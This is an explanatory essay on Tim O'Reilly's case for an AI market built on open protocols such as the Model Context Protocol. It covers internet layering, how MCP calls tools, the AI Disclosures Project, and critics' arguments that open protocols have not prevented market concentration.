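# Open internet protocols as Tim O'Reilly's model for an open AI ecosystem

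## Internet protocols, the Model Context Protocol and O'Reilly's project

Tim O'Reilly, who founded the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, argues that artificial intelligence should grow the way the internet did, through protocols that anyone may build on without permission. A protocol is a shared set of rules that independently built systems use to exchange information. He wants to avoid a future of closed platforms, in which a few AI companies decide who may connect to what. His leading example of a protocol for AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

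### What happens when a web page loads

O'Reilly described the internet side of the comparison in a March 2025 essay for the AI Disclosures Project (2025), the research group he runs with the economist Ilan Strauss. His example is a reader who clicks a link to a page on substack.com.

The browser first has to find the right machine. Machines on the internet have numeric IP addresses, but people use names, so the browser looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread across many organizations' computers. The company Verisign maintains the registry of names ending in .com. The registry's entry for substack.com points to a nameserver that another company, Cloudflare, runs for Substack. This nameserver holds the authoritative records for that name and returns the IP address.

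Two protocols, usually called TCP/IP together, then carry the message. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) cuts a long message into small packets at one end and reassembles them at the other. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts a destination address on each packet, and routers use that address to pass the packet along. Neither protocol restricts what the packets contain, so TCP/IP can carry email and video as readily as web pages. It also runs over copper wire, fiber or satellite links.

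Another protocol, HTTP, governs what the browser and the web server send each other inside those packets. The browser names the page it wants, identifies what kind of program it is, and lists the languages, content types and encodings it can handle. The server returns a status code (200 for success, 404 for a page it cannot find) and, if the request succeeds, the page.

Engineers call this arrangement layering. HTTP relies on TCP/IP for delivery, but TCP/IP works the same whether or not HTTP exists. When Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first web software, he did not have to ask network operators to change anything.

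The same separation explains why a new browser needs nobody's approval. If its requests follow the rules of HTTP, existing servers can answer them. A site's owner can still turn visitors away by requiring a login or payment, or post a notice telling automated programs to keep out, but those restrictions apply only to that site. Starting a new site takes a server and a domain name. O'Reilly describes the .com registry as centralized, but it ordinarily records who holds a name without reviewing what the holder plans to do with it.

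### The architecture of participation

O'Reilly uses the term "architecture of participation" for a system in which anyone who follows the rules can add or replace a part without permission. He came to the idea through Unix, the operating system that researchers at AT&T began writing around 1970. His *Why Open Source Matters for AI* (summer 2026) presents the puzzle that Unix flourished as a collaborative project even though AT&T supplied it under a proprietary license, while OpenOffice, a free rival to Microsoft's office software, had open code but never built much of a community.

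His answer was that Unix, unlike OpenOffice, was easy to separate into parts. Unix had a small kernel, the core program that manages the machine, and many small programs that each did one job. In an early talk, which the blog plungerman reproduces, he takes the working rules from Brian Kernighan and Rob Pike's textbook *The Unix Programming Environment*. Programs should use plain text as their common data format, read from "standard input", write to "standard output", and be small enough to chain together. For instance, one Unix program sorts the lines of a file and another counts repeated lines, so chaining them together counts how often each line occurs. Anyone can swap in a faster sorting program, and the counting program will still work.

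Design was probably only part of the explanation. A 1956 antitrust settlement barred AT&T from selling computers and required it to license its patents to anyone interested, so the company had less reason than most to guard Unix closely.

The phrase "architecture of participation" is a little older than the essay that made it known. O'Reilly's archive page *Open Source Software* lists an April 2003 post with the same title, drawn from an email exchange with Adam Turoff about open source. The essay, O'Reilly's *The Architecture of Participation* (2004), applies the term to systems "designed for user contribution". Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system, had told O'Reilly that he could not have done the same for Windows even with its source code. The layers of Windows depended on each other too tightly for a single developer to drop in a replacement. O'Reilly concluded that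 any system built around communications protocols invites participation by its nature. He saw the same quality in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards and where, especially in the early years, anyone with something to say could take part by joining a mailing list. He also saw it in the "View Source" command of web browsers, which let amateurs learn to make web pages by reading other people's.

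The 2004 idea was broader than the one O'Reilly uses now. It included systems owned by companies, such as Napster, the music-sharing service, where each user's downloads automatically enlarged the shared collection, and Amazon, which through consistent effort had added a participatory design to an ordinary shop. By June 2026, in *The Architecture of Participation*, O'Reilly (2026) argues that what mattered most about the web and open source was that they had no central gatekeepers, meaning companies whose permission others need in order to reach users, data or a market. He now uses Amazon as an example of a system that small businesses join on terms they do not control. His argument about AI uses the later, narrower sense of the idea.

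In a December 2025 essay, *What MCP and Claude Skills Teach Us About Open Source for AI*, O'Reilly breaks the idea into four properties:

- **Legibility:** a person can understand what one component does without understanding the whole system.
- **Modifiability:** a person can change one piece without rewriting the rest.
- **Composability:** the pieces work together through simple, well-defined interfaces.
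- **Shareability:** a small contribution is useful to people who have not adopted all of the contributor's other software.

The Unix sorting program has all four. An open license alone guarantees none of them. O'Reilly had made this point years before in a column excerpted in Linux Today's *Ask Tim*. He argued that access to source code is necessary but not sufficient, as developers found when they faced the huge code bases of OpenOffice and the Mozilla browser.

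### How the Model Context Protocol works

A language model on its own only produces text. To search a company's files or submit a bug report, it needs other software that connects it to the systems where these are kept. Most online services have an API (application programming interface), through which other software can use their data and functions on terms the service sets. Every API is different, so before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the developers of each AI application had to write separate code for each one.

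David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic to replace that custom work. In *Fireside Chat*, a 2026 interview, Soria Parra compares it to USB, since the maker of a tool builds one connection that any AI assistant can use. The MCP client is the part of an AI application that makes requests, and the MCP server is the program that offers the client a service's tools or data. According to the Lossless Group's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a client can use a server to call tools (actions such as a search), fetch resources (data such as a file) and load prompts (ready-made instructions).

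The two sides exchange messages in JSON-RPC, an older convention than MCP, which lets one program call a function in another by sending it short, structured text. Suppose a company runs an MCP server for its support database, and a manager asks an AI assistant which customers have reported login errors this week.

1. The client sends a request named `tools/list`. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in plain language, and the inputs the tool takes.
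2. The application passes those descriptions to the model along with the manager's question. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_tickets",
    "arguments": {"topic": "login error", "since": "2026-11-30"}
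  }
}
```

4. The server translates this into whatever form the database's own API requires, collects the result and returns it under the same `id`, so that the client can match the answer to the request.
5. The application adds the result to the model's context, the data about the user and the task that the model works from. The model then writes its answer or calls another tool.

MCP differs from an ordinary API at step 2. A programmer reads an API's documentation once and writes fixed code for it, whereas with MCP the model reads the description at the time of use. This is why O'Reilly, in the December 2025 essay, describes an MCP server as a kind of prompt made into a reusable component.

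As step 4 shows, MCP is a layer on top of the service's API, much as HTTP is a layer on top of TCP/IP. The analogy is imperfect because TCP/IP is an open standard, while the API beneath an MCP server belongs to the service, which can charge for it, restrict it or close it. O'Reilly's own group acknowledges this in *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), which calls for open protocols "backed by open APIs".

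MCP has changed considerably since its release. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now hosts it, says MCP was originally designed for one application to communicate with a server program on the same computer through stdio, the standard input and output of Unix. Using it over the internet took more steps. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, shows that the client used to send one HTTP request to open a session and receive a session number, then a second request with that number to call the tool.

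The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server that must remember something between calls issues a label, which the client sends back as an ordinary input. HTTP also treats each request as complete in itself, so MCP is now closer to the web protocol that O'Reilly compares it with. MCP has also become easier to implement, and Willison built three pieces of software for the new version in the week it came out.

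### Counting connectors and permissions

Soria Parra describes what MCP solves as the "classic NxM problem". Take 10 AI applications and 50 services. If every application needs its own connector to every service, developers have to write 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. With a common protocol, each application implements the client side once and each service implements the server side once, which makes 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. (Soria Parra's own formula is N+M+1; the extra one is presumably the protocol itself.)

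The saving depends on the number of applications and services. With two of each, the count is four either way. Newcomers also gain more than established companies, which had already written much of their code. An eleventh application would once have needed 50 connectors to match its rivals, and now needs one client. A fifty-first service would have needed ten connectors, and now needs one server. This advantage for newcomers makes the protocol relevant to market competition as well as engineering convenience. Still, 60 is a best case, since it assumes that every service offers a server, that every application will accept any server, and that one implementation costs about as much to build as one connector.

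MCP does not reduce the number of account permissions in the same way. A server for someone's email has to verify whose email it may open and which application is making the request. For this, MCP uses OAuth, an existing standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. Each authorization covers one application and one account, so a person who used all 10 applications with all 50 services could face as many as 500 separate authorizations, with or without MCP.

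Some of the surrounding work has become easier. An application normally has to register with a service before it can ask that service's users for access, which repeats the multiplication problem. The developer Raj (2026), in *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, reports that MCP now prefers "Client ID Metadata Documents", in which an application publishes one description of itself that any service can read. Raj also describes a June 2026 extension for workplaces. When an employee logs in, the company's identity system can grant access to every approved MCP server at once. This removes most of the repeated consent, but someone at the company has to decide which servers to approve.

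The July 2026 version made six further refinements to the rules, but the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* still describes a typical installation as a chain that can include a user, a host application, several clients and servers, separate authorization servers, and the underlying databases or APIs, often belonging to different organizations. Establishing accountability along that chain is harder than controlling access. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025) contrasts AI agents with conventional business software, where a company sets up an account for a program that does the same thing every day. An agent chooses which systems to use as it goes, and the company may struggle to trace its decisions afterwards.

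MCP differs less from the early internet in these respects than it might seem. In O'Reilly's own account of a web request, sites layer authentication on top.

### The AI Disclosures Project

O'Reilly has spent most of his career publishing and organizing around open software. The Social Science Research Council credits him with coining the term "open source", but in his own biography O'Reilly claims only that his company hosted the 1998 summit where the leaders of the free software movement formally adopted it. Strauss is an economist with a doctorate from the New School for Social Research in New York.

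They launched the AI Disclosures Project on 18 July 2024, when the Social Science Research Council published *Launching the AI Disclosures Project* (2024). The project initially focused on what companies should reveal about their AI systems. One of its first essays, which the AI Disclosures Project (2025) reposted on its first anniversary, was about what AI could learn from accounting standards. The project moved from disclosures to protocols through an analogy. In the March 2025 essay, O'Reilly argued that every networking protocol is also a system of disclosures, because each side has to state certain facts in a fixed form before the other can act on them. A browser, for example, states which formats it accepts. An MCP server's list of tools also fits this description. The group's current mission statement, *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets*, puts protocols first in its work.

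The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit in New York, housed the project at first and published its papers, including *Protocols and Power*. That arrangement has ended; Strauss dates his post there from 2024 to 2026. Code for Science & Society, a US charity, is now the project's fiscal sponsor, according to the AI Disclosures Project's *Be a part of our mission*. The charity receives tax-deductible donations for the project and gives it administrative support.

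O'Reilly and Strauss had earlier worked with the economist Mariana Mazzucato at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose, studying how large platforms extract economic rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay. The Social Science Research Council's *Working Papers* lists that research separately, as "earlier work". Strauss ran the institute's digital economy research from 2022 to 2024 and remains an honorary senior research fellow. O'Reilly is probably no longer affiliated with the institute. An undated short biography calls him a visiting professor of practice there, but his current biography omits the post, and the AI Disclosures Project's people page gives O'Reilly Media as his only affiliation.

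Foundations have funded the project. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation (2024) gave $250,000 for work on standards for disclosing and auditing how AI companies manage their systems. Strauss lists another $250,000 from the Omidyar Network, $150,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and $25,000 from the Economic Security Project. The Rockefeller Foundation hosted a meeting of 20 experts for the project in Bellagio, Italy, in the spring of 2026. None of these funders is an AI company, though the project keeps in touch with the companies it writes about. O'Reilly showed a draft of his December 2025 essay to the Anthropic staff who work on MCP, took their technical corrections, and noted that the opinions were his own.

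## O'Reilly's case for an AI market built on open protocols

O'Reilly developed his argument in essays and talks from March 2025 to late 2026, and none of them contains all of it. Put together at its strongest, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Parties that follow a protocol disclose what the others need in order to act independently, and this gives regulators points to observe. (A description of existing networks, which he extends to AI.)
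2. Simple standards that evolve through use beat comprehensive ones that committees plan in advance. (History.)
3. A network that anyone can extend, like a road system, produces more innovation than one run from a center, like a railroad. AI could still become either. (History, followed by a forecast.)
4. Each era of computing began with distributed innovation and ended with gatekeepers. AI is at the beginning, so it is too early to pick a winner. (History, followed by a forecast.)
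5. AI models are becoming interchangeable, and the advantage is moving to whoever controls users' context. (Forecast.)

Therefore, the industry should adopt open protocols now, while no company is strong enough to dictate terms.

O'Reilly's conclusion depends on his forecasts as well as his history, so it could be wrong even if the history is right. The most important forecast is that models will be interchangeable. If one company's model were far better than the rest, people would use it whatever protocols it supported.

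### Disclosures that software acts on

O'Reilly started from dissatisfaction with proposed laws on AI disclosure. By July 2024, legislators in 15 US states had considered at least 40 measures on AI disclosures or disclaimers, according to a count he cites in the AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025). Most would have required only a warning that AI had produced content or made a decision. He compares such warnings to ingredient lists on food, which are sometimes useful but achieve only a small part of what disclosure could.

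Information that software discloses through a protocol can change how the recipient responds. In *The Missing Mechanisms of the Agentic Economy*, which O'Reilly Media published in March 2026, O'Reilly points out that a server may respond differently to a command-line tool than to a graphical browser, because each identifies itself with a "user-agent string". AI agents would have more to disclose. In March 2025, he asked whom an agent represents, whether it has authority for what it is attempting, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. He also included the technologist Robin Berjon's question of whether an agent owes its loyalty to the user or to the company that created it.

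O'Reilly took a plan for how this might work from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* by Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025). The paper defines agent infrastructure as the technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that shape how agents deal with the world. If training an agent to behave well is like training a driver, infrastructure is like traffic lights and roundabouts. It is meant to attribute actions to particular agents or people, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Under one proposal, "identity binding", an agent's phone calls could carry a tag that links them to the person controlling it, much as a license plate links a car to its driver, though the person's name need not be public. Under another, certification, agents could avoid other agents that lack certain safeguards, just as browsers already warn people about sites that do not use HTTPS,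 the encrypted form of HTTP.

O'Reilly called MCP a step in this direction, but it is a small one. A server's list of tools doesn't identify the person responsible for the agent that calls them. Following a protocol also doesn't make a disclosure true, since any program can send the user-agent string of a popular browser. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies could design agent protocols to serve their own financial interests. For instance, a company that depends on advertising might prefer a protocol that makes ads hard for agents to block.

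O'Reilly makes his argument about regulators more clearly in the March 2026 essay. Police watch for speeding on the road, banks monitor payment networks for fraud, and email services filter spam in transit. He wants regulators to look for similar points in AI, though he concedes that they are "still emerging". Each of his examples has someone positioned to observe the activity, but no outsider is in that position when a company's own agent calls its own MCP server.

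Protocols would also not reveal the internal metrics companies use to tune their products, which the AI Disclosures Project first wanted them to disclose. AI companies now treat a model's persuasiveness as a risk to reduce, but O'Reilly feared in March 2025 that a company funded by advertising would want to increase it. No network protocol would reveal that change. A year later, he wrote that the political opening for disclosure rules had been "very short" and that the project looked for other sources of leverage because it had missed that opening.

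### Planned standards and evolved ones

Early in O'Reilly's career, the favorite to become the global computer network was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a seven-layer design supported by European telephone monopolies and most governments. The internet's protocols came from a loose group of researchers. Anyone who wanted the Internet Engineering Task Force to adopt an idea had to bring working software that could exchange data with other people's. David Clark, one of the internet's architects, described the method as "rough consensus and running code". The internet won, and OSI is now used mainly to teach networking. In March 2025 O'Reilly concluded that AI disclosures should start with a minimal set and grow.

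The technologist Anil Dash came to a similar view from selling software. Dash (2025) recalls that one product's developers kept wanting to improve on ChatGPT's ordinary API, although customers were better off with the same interface as everyone else's. The web runs on HTML, the language of web pages, even though it was, in his words, a "garbage spec".

Apache, the open source web server, is O'Reilly's example of how a simple core can grow. In the 1990s Netscape and Microsoft were adding functions to their own web servers, and Apache seemed to be falling behind. But Apache had an extension layer, so outside developers could add competing features without waiting for its own team. His December 2025 essay, published by O'Reilly Media, names Kafka and Spark among its examples, but these are separate data systems that the Apache Software Foundation hosts, and neither plugs into the web server.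 Modules for running Perl or PHP programs would have been better examples. By March 2026 he saw the same pattern in MCP's extensions, which let developers try different additions around a small core.

O'Reilly borrowed a distinction between APIs and protocols from Venkatesh Rao of Summer of Protocols, a research program of the Ethereum Foundation. Rao calls an API an "engineered agreement", which one dominant party enforces, and a protocol an "engineered argument", which the participants keep having.

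Some of O'Reilly's other historical examples fit the premise less well. He reports that US towns could collect fines from drivers by changing speed limits without notice, until laws in the 1940s made them post signs. Road signs evolved, but they became dependable only through legislation. Committees have also produced successful standards, such as GSM for mobile phones, which European telephone administrations planned and most of the world adopted.

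O'Reilly's own account also raises a difficulty, because a standard that starts small can keep its early gaps for a very long time. He repeats Rao's observation that protocols spread slowly and then become almost impossible to dislodge. SMTP, the email protocol, dates from 1982. Its designers included no way to verify a sender, and mail providers have been patching that omission for decades.

### Roads and railroads

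A road system connects places without specifying what is at each end or what kind of vehicle makes the trip. A farmer can add a gravel driveway, a company can build a private turnpike, and Tesla could put charging stations along roads that had mostly served gasoline cars. By contrast, a railroad is centrally controlled, serves a fairly fixed set of stations with one type of vehicle, and charges for each trip.

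In March 2025 O'Reilly compared OpenAI's business of selling metered access to its models through an API to a railroad. He compared the alternative to a road system, with shared standards connecting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a strong open-weight model, which he thought made this alternative more plausible.

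The comparison joins two kinds of openness, open protocols and open weights, that can exist separately. A closed, metered model can use MCP as easily as an open-weight one, and by March 2026 O'Reilly was writing that it did not matter whose model or API a developer used as long as everyone followed the protocol. He had already shifted the emphasis in December 2025, when he called open weights "necessary but not sufficient". He argued that opening the weights alone would be like Intel publishing its chip designs in the PC era, which might have helped some people but would not have produced Linux or Apache. He expected most developers to contribute through MCP servers and other components they could read and change.

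AI also differs from the internet in cost. Carrying one more packet across the internet costs almost nothing, while every answer from a large model uses expensive computing that someone has to pay for, even if the protocols are open. By June 2026 O'Reilly had gone further, arguing that open weights "running on three companies' servers is not sovereignty". His argument now included data centers, chips and electricity, which communication protocols don't supply.

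### Crowning a winner too early

O'Reilly made the historical case most fully in O'Reilly Media's *An Architecture of Participation for AI* (2025). He had earlier emailed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to complain about the industry's winner-takes-all plans. He divides computing into three eras. IBM came to dominate mainframes, Microsoft dominated personal computers, and Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple dominated the internet and mobile phones. Each era began with distributed innovation, then went through fierce competition before these companies became gatekeepers.

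O'Reilly argued that investors repeatedly expect the next monopolist to dominate the same part of the industry as the last one. When personal computers arrived, companies raced to dominate hardware because IBM had, but Microsoft won through software. Netscape, which made an early web browser, then tried to become the Microsoft of the internet. AOL, an online service, understood that content and community would matter more than software, but it acted as though consolidation had already begun. In May 2025, O'Reilly thought OpenAI was more likely to be the next Netscape or AOL than the next Google. He also objected that when a few investors pick winners early and give them enough capital to drown out competitors, the result is "a kind of central planning".

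The essay describes distributed beginnings for the personal computer and internet eras but not for mainframes, so the pattern rests on two cases. The history is also as good a reason to expect that some company will win as it is to doubt that OpenAI will. O'Reilly accepted in June 2026 that capture seems to be a natural part of the cycle. In a keynote on 2 December 2026, according to notes in Tamari (2026), *Tim O'Reilly keynote*, he described technology's history as alternating between open innovation and enclosure, with people who work "for the love of it" finding the way out each time. On that view, protocols can at most lengthen the open period and spread its gains more widely.

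Events since May 2025 support the narrower claim that nobody has won yet. In July 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans observed that the leading labs overtake one another every month or two, and he saw no sustainable lead and no clear path to one (Evans, 2026). But with only a handful of labs competing, the market is already well past the open stage at which O'Reilly's history begins.

### When models become interchangeable

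If several models can meet customers' needs, a company must give them another reason to stay. In July 2025, Moure and colleagues proposed that this reason would be context. Each conversation, uploaded file or coding session gives an application more to work with, which improves its results. Better results attract more users, who supply more data. Leaving also becomes harder, because the accumulated data stays behind. They described companies reinforcing this cycle by bundling assistants into products people already use, as Google does with Gemini in its office software, and by making memory a feature in itself.

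That loop combines two effects. An assistant that remembers a person's projects becomes more useful to that person, which produces lock-in. A large number of users helps the company win new ones only if it also uses their data to improve the product for everybody, so a company could have strong lock-in and still struggle to grow.

The evidence in July 2025 that models were becoming interchangeable was reasonable but selective. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had "competitive capabilities". Cursor, a code editor that let programmers choose among several companies' models, had grown from nothing to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months.

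In *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, published in July 2026 in the AI Disclosures Project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, O'Reilly describes an informal test of moving his work between AI models. He had used up his allowance of Anthropic's Fable partway through a project, so he gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a zip file with the training data and a written summary of the work so far, and Sol continued the project. Everything else was harder to move. He had tried to turn some of his work with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, into a skill, a file of instructions that teaches an AI agent a task, so that colleagues could use it. The skill was less portable than he had expected because it worked better with his context than with anyone else's, and he called the whole relationship lock-in.

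That supports both halves of the premise, but he was switching between two of the best closed models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, and the leading labs have stronger unreleased models. Someone working at the limit of what models can do will notice the difference, though someone sorting customer complaints may never notice it.

Anthropic expects its advantage to grow. In a passage Willison (2026) quoted in November, the company describes "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train with 100 units of hardware a model that would once have needed 400. It says these improvements build on one another and are hard to replicate, and that Claude will eventually discover them by itself. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that forecast, but if the forecast is right, the premise will fail for the most valuable work, and the best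 model will again be a source of power. For now the premise holds among the top closed labs and for everyday tasks, which is narrower than the world of open-weight models O'Reilly described in March 2025.

### From protocols to missing mechanisms

A protocol can connect an agent to a publisher's database without settling who pays whom. O'Reilly raised this problem in December 2025, when he complained that AI companies had no way to recognize or pay the people whose work their models draw on. In 2026 it became the center of his argument. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research on agent protocols for leaving out the economic model that open access would need.

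His term for what is absent, "missing mechanisms", comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works backward from a desired outcome to the market rules that would produce it. Leonid Hurwicz founded it in the 1960s with the problem of a planner who needs information scattered among many people, each of whom will reveal it only if doing so is in their interest. In March 2026 O'Reilly listed mechanisms that a market of AI agents still lacked, among them:

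| Mechanism | What it would do | O'Reilly's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills market | Let experts sell skills to people who run agents | O'Reilly Media is working out how to sell its authors' knowledge this way |
| Quality control | Certify skills and keep them current | A medical skill has to follow the latest clinical guidelines |
| Registry | Help agents find services | The registry of internet domain names |
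| Search | Rank skills and services by how well they fit the task | Google's unpaid results, which ignored price |
| Payment | Charge for a skill or a single tool call | Several proposals, none of which had caught on |
| Tiered access | Offer different users different tools on one server | Free and paying O'Reilly subscribers |
| Neutral routing | Choose the service that suits the user best | ChatGPT showing Booking.com or Airbnb |

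O'Reilly recounts that Network Solutions, which ran the early domain name registry under a US government contract, planned to stop running it when the government said it would stop paying. Then the company realized it could charge for names, and registration became a surprisingly large business.

O'Reilly returns most often to the model of YouTube's Content ID, from a brief mention in March 2025 to his speech for PyCon Ireland on 20 November 2026, *Reclaiming our Freedom in the AI Era*. Music companies had been demanding that YouTube take down videos that used their songs. Content ID compares each upload with recordings supplied by rights holders. When it finds a match, the rights holder can leave the video up and collect advertising revenue from it. Music companies, video makers and Google came to share the income. O'Reilly heard the story from a Google engineer, Doug Eck, and says he does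 not know how Google reached the decision.

Content ID is an awkward precedent for an argument against gatekeepers. It works because every video passes through one company, which runs the matching, sells the advertisements and sets the terms. Yet O'Reilly ends *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*, the version of the March 2026 essay in the Asimov's Addendum newsletter, by calling for mechanisms "that no single gatekeeper can control". Matching would also be harder for AI, because software can detect a copied song in a video, but a model's answer may draw on thousands of sources without copying any of them.

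Payment is easier when an agent fetches material as it needs it, because the server receives a separate request each time. At the AI Disclosures Project's spring 2026 meeting in Bellagio, Alex Hancock demonstrated an agent that retrieved web content through MCP with attribution and payment attached. That approach could pay publishers for new requests, but not for work already used to train models.

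O'Reilly uses "mechanism design" more loosely than economists do. He counts packet switching and Google's search ranking as examples, and in the PyCon speech he cheerfully admitted he had stolen the term. Economists would expect specific rules and a demonstration that self-interested people will behave as intended under them, but his list mostly names the outcomes. He would probably reply, as he did in that speech, that successful mechanisms tend to evolve and people discover them in practice. In October 2026 the AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* listed a memory protocol as launched, a skills marketplace as work in progress, and a registry for valuable information as a concept note.

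By then, protocols were one part of a larger program. The published summary of his November lecture, *What Happened to Silicon Valley?* (2026), ties the value of a technology to the rules, incentives and interfaces around it, and recommends openness, portability and interoperability.

### What O'Reilly Media stands to gain

Tim O'Reilly's company, O'Reilly Media, sells expertise. In a talk for the conference organizer IT Revolution, he described AI as a challenge to "strategic moats based on our unique expertise". A market in which AI companies absorb books and sell the answers is bad for his company, which would do much better if agents paid for access to a publisher's own server.

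His May 2025 essay on the three eras was also part of Microsoft's launch of NLWeb the same day. NLWeb is open source software that lets visitors ask a website questions in ordinary language and makes the site available to agents as an MCP server. O'Reilly disclosed in the essay that Nadella had offered O'Reilly Media a part in the launch. O'Reilly Media's press release, *O'Reilly Joins Forces with Microsoft to Launch Open Source NLWeb* (2025), called the arrangement a "strategic collaboration" and promised conversational search across 59,000 books.

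O'Reilly Media now runs an MCP server, Expert Intelligence, that lets a model consult the company's material. O'Reilly's *Human-Pilled* (2026) gives an example of its value. An engineering manager at the company wanted to hire another person, and an AI agent that had analyzed the department's work agreed. Andrew Odewahn, the chief technology officer, then asked what O'Reilly's experts would say. Drawing on Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, the model concluded that a new hire would make matters worse. It recommended finding out why the team had so much repetitive manual work and then restructuring.

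O'Reilly does not report whether the second answer was better. He also says that much of the knowledge was already in the model, because AI companies had "more or less pirated our books", and that the answer changed simply because Odewahn told the model to consult particular experts. If so, a user might get much the same result by naming the book in a prompt, without paying O'Reilly Media, and a market for expertise would need to offer something more than that.

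## Why open protocols may not stop concentration, and O'Reilly's replies

The most serious objections to O'Reilly's argument come mostly from people who like open protocols but doubt that protocols alone can keep a market open. One of them, Mark Nottingham, has worked on web standards since the late 1990s and attended the AI Disclosures Project's 2026 meeting in Bellagio. O'Reilly accepts much of their criticism.

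### Email and the web

Email and the web both run on open protocols, yet a few companies dominate both. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (December 2023) explains how this can happen. It appears in the same series as the internet's official standards but gives his own views.

SMTP, the email protocol, lets anyone run a mail server that can exchange messages with any other. But defending against spam made running a server so much work that many organizations handed the job to a large provider. Each provider also uses its own criteria to identify spam. If a large provider rejects mail from a small server, that server's users cannot email a great many people, and its operator can do little about it.

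The chat protocol XMPP had a different weakness. It lets people on different services message each other, but only if both services allow it. Many of the largest services chose not to, so their users could message only people on the same service.

Nottingham concludes that decentralized standards may be necessary but are not sufficient, because standards bodies cannot control much of the pressure toward concentration, such as economies of scale. In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?*, a shorter version for the Internet Society, Nottingham adds that concentration "has a habit of popping up elsewhere" after engineers remove it from one place.

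O'Reilly's warning about SOAP, an earlier protocol for connecting programs over the web, is directly relevant to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). SOAP did so little by itself that vendors could insist on their own extensions, which benefited the vendors with the most market power. O'Reilly considers MCP's extensions a strength. MCP's core is useful without them, so for now it looks more like Apache than SOAP. That could change if the largest AI companies began to require particular extensions.

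O'Reilly concedes that open protocols did not prevent concentration in the past. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure and colleagues write that HTTP and SMTP let anyone enter, "yet markets still tipped". But they argue that the winners earned their positions, at least initially, because Google, Amazon and Facebook "beat rivals simply by working better".

This is only partly right. Google may well have earned its lead and then kept it by means other than product quality. The same article credits Google's lead in email and browsers to both superior products and "cross-app integrations", which help a company that is already large even if its next product is mediocre. In August 2024 a US federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default.

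### How innovators turn into rent collectors

O'Reilly set out a theory of that second stage in an April 2024 essay for O'Reilly Media, before MCP existed. He divides economic rents into two kinds. "Rising tide rents" are the unusual profits an innovator makes until competitors catch up, an idea he takes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. "Robber baron rents" come from power over people who have no alternative.

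While a market is growing, a company can increase its profits by attracting new users and serving them well. When growth slows, investors still expect profits to rise, so the same company tends to take more from the users and suppliers it already has. O'Reilly blames these incentives more than executives' character.

O'Reilly places the turning point for the internet companies in the early 2010s. The share of US adults using the internet rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011, but stayed at 83% in 2013 and 2014. Amazon launched its marketplace advertising business in 2016. By the time of O'Reilly's essay, a typical page of Amazon search results had 16 advertisements and only four products ranked on merit.

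Shoppers kept clicking on whatever was at the top. O'Reilly and his colleagues at University College London found that the most-clicked sponsored products cost 17% more than the results they displaced and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measure of price, quality and popularity. In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato describe Amazon as making visibility "conditional on payment". Merchants who had once reached the top of the page by selling a good product now had to pay to appear there, and they passed some of the cost on to customers.

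The evidence is strongest for Amazon. O'Reilly himself says the harm at Google is smaller, since a large share of searches there carry no advertising. *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, by O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato, develops the underlying theory mainly for businesses that sell advertising. The theory may not fully apply to AI companies that sell subscriptions or metered access, which would have to extract rents in other ways, such as by raising prices or letting quality decline.

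If the theory is right, it weakens O'Reilly's reply, because even a company that won fairly would turn against its users once growth slowed. The web's open protocols did not prevent that.

O'Reilly had a better answer by the summer of 2026. In *Why Open Source Matters for AI*, he argues that a market stays open if people can easily swap one component for another. Nottingham also wants standards designed so that users can change providers without losing much. On this view, a dominant company is tolerable as long as its users can leave. With AI, their ability to leave depends heavily on whether they can take their context with them.

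### What a service chooses to expose

An MCP server sits on top of a service's API, so it can pass along only what the API provides. Moure and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and identify two risks: a service may close or restrict its API, or keep it open but leave out the most valuable data.

Several technology companies have restricted outside access to their services. Reddit, Twitter and Meta all put APIs behind a paywall or shut them down. Salesforce (which owns Slack), Atlassian and Notion limited access by Glean, a company whose software searches across a business's applications, while launching products that competed with it.

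Slack also changed its rules for developers in general. According to its 2025 documentation, many outside commercial applications could request a channel's history once per minute and receive at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an application would need ten hours to read a channel with 9,000 messages.

A second, less visible risk is that companies can withhold what they know about users from competitors and developers. Meta used people's Facebook and Instagram history to personalize its chatbot, but a competing chatbot could not obtain the same profile. OpenAI did not let developers read what ChatGPT remembered about a user, even if the user agreed.

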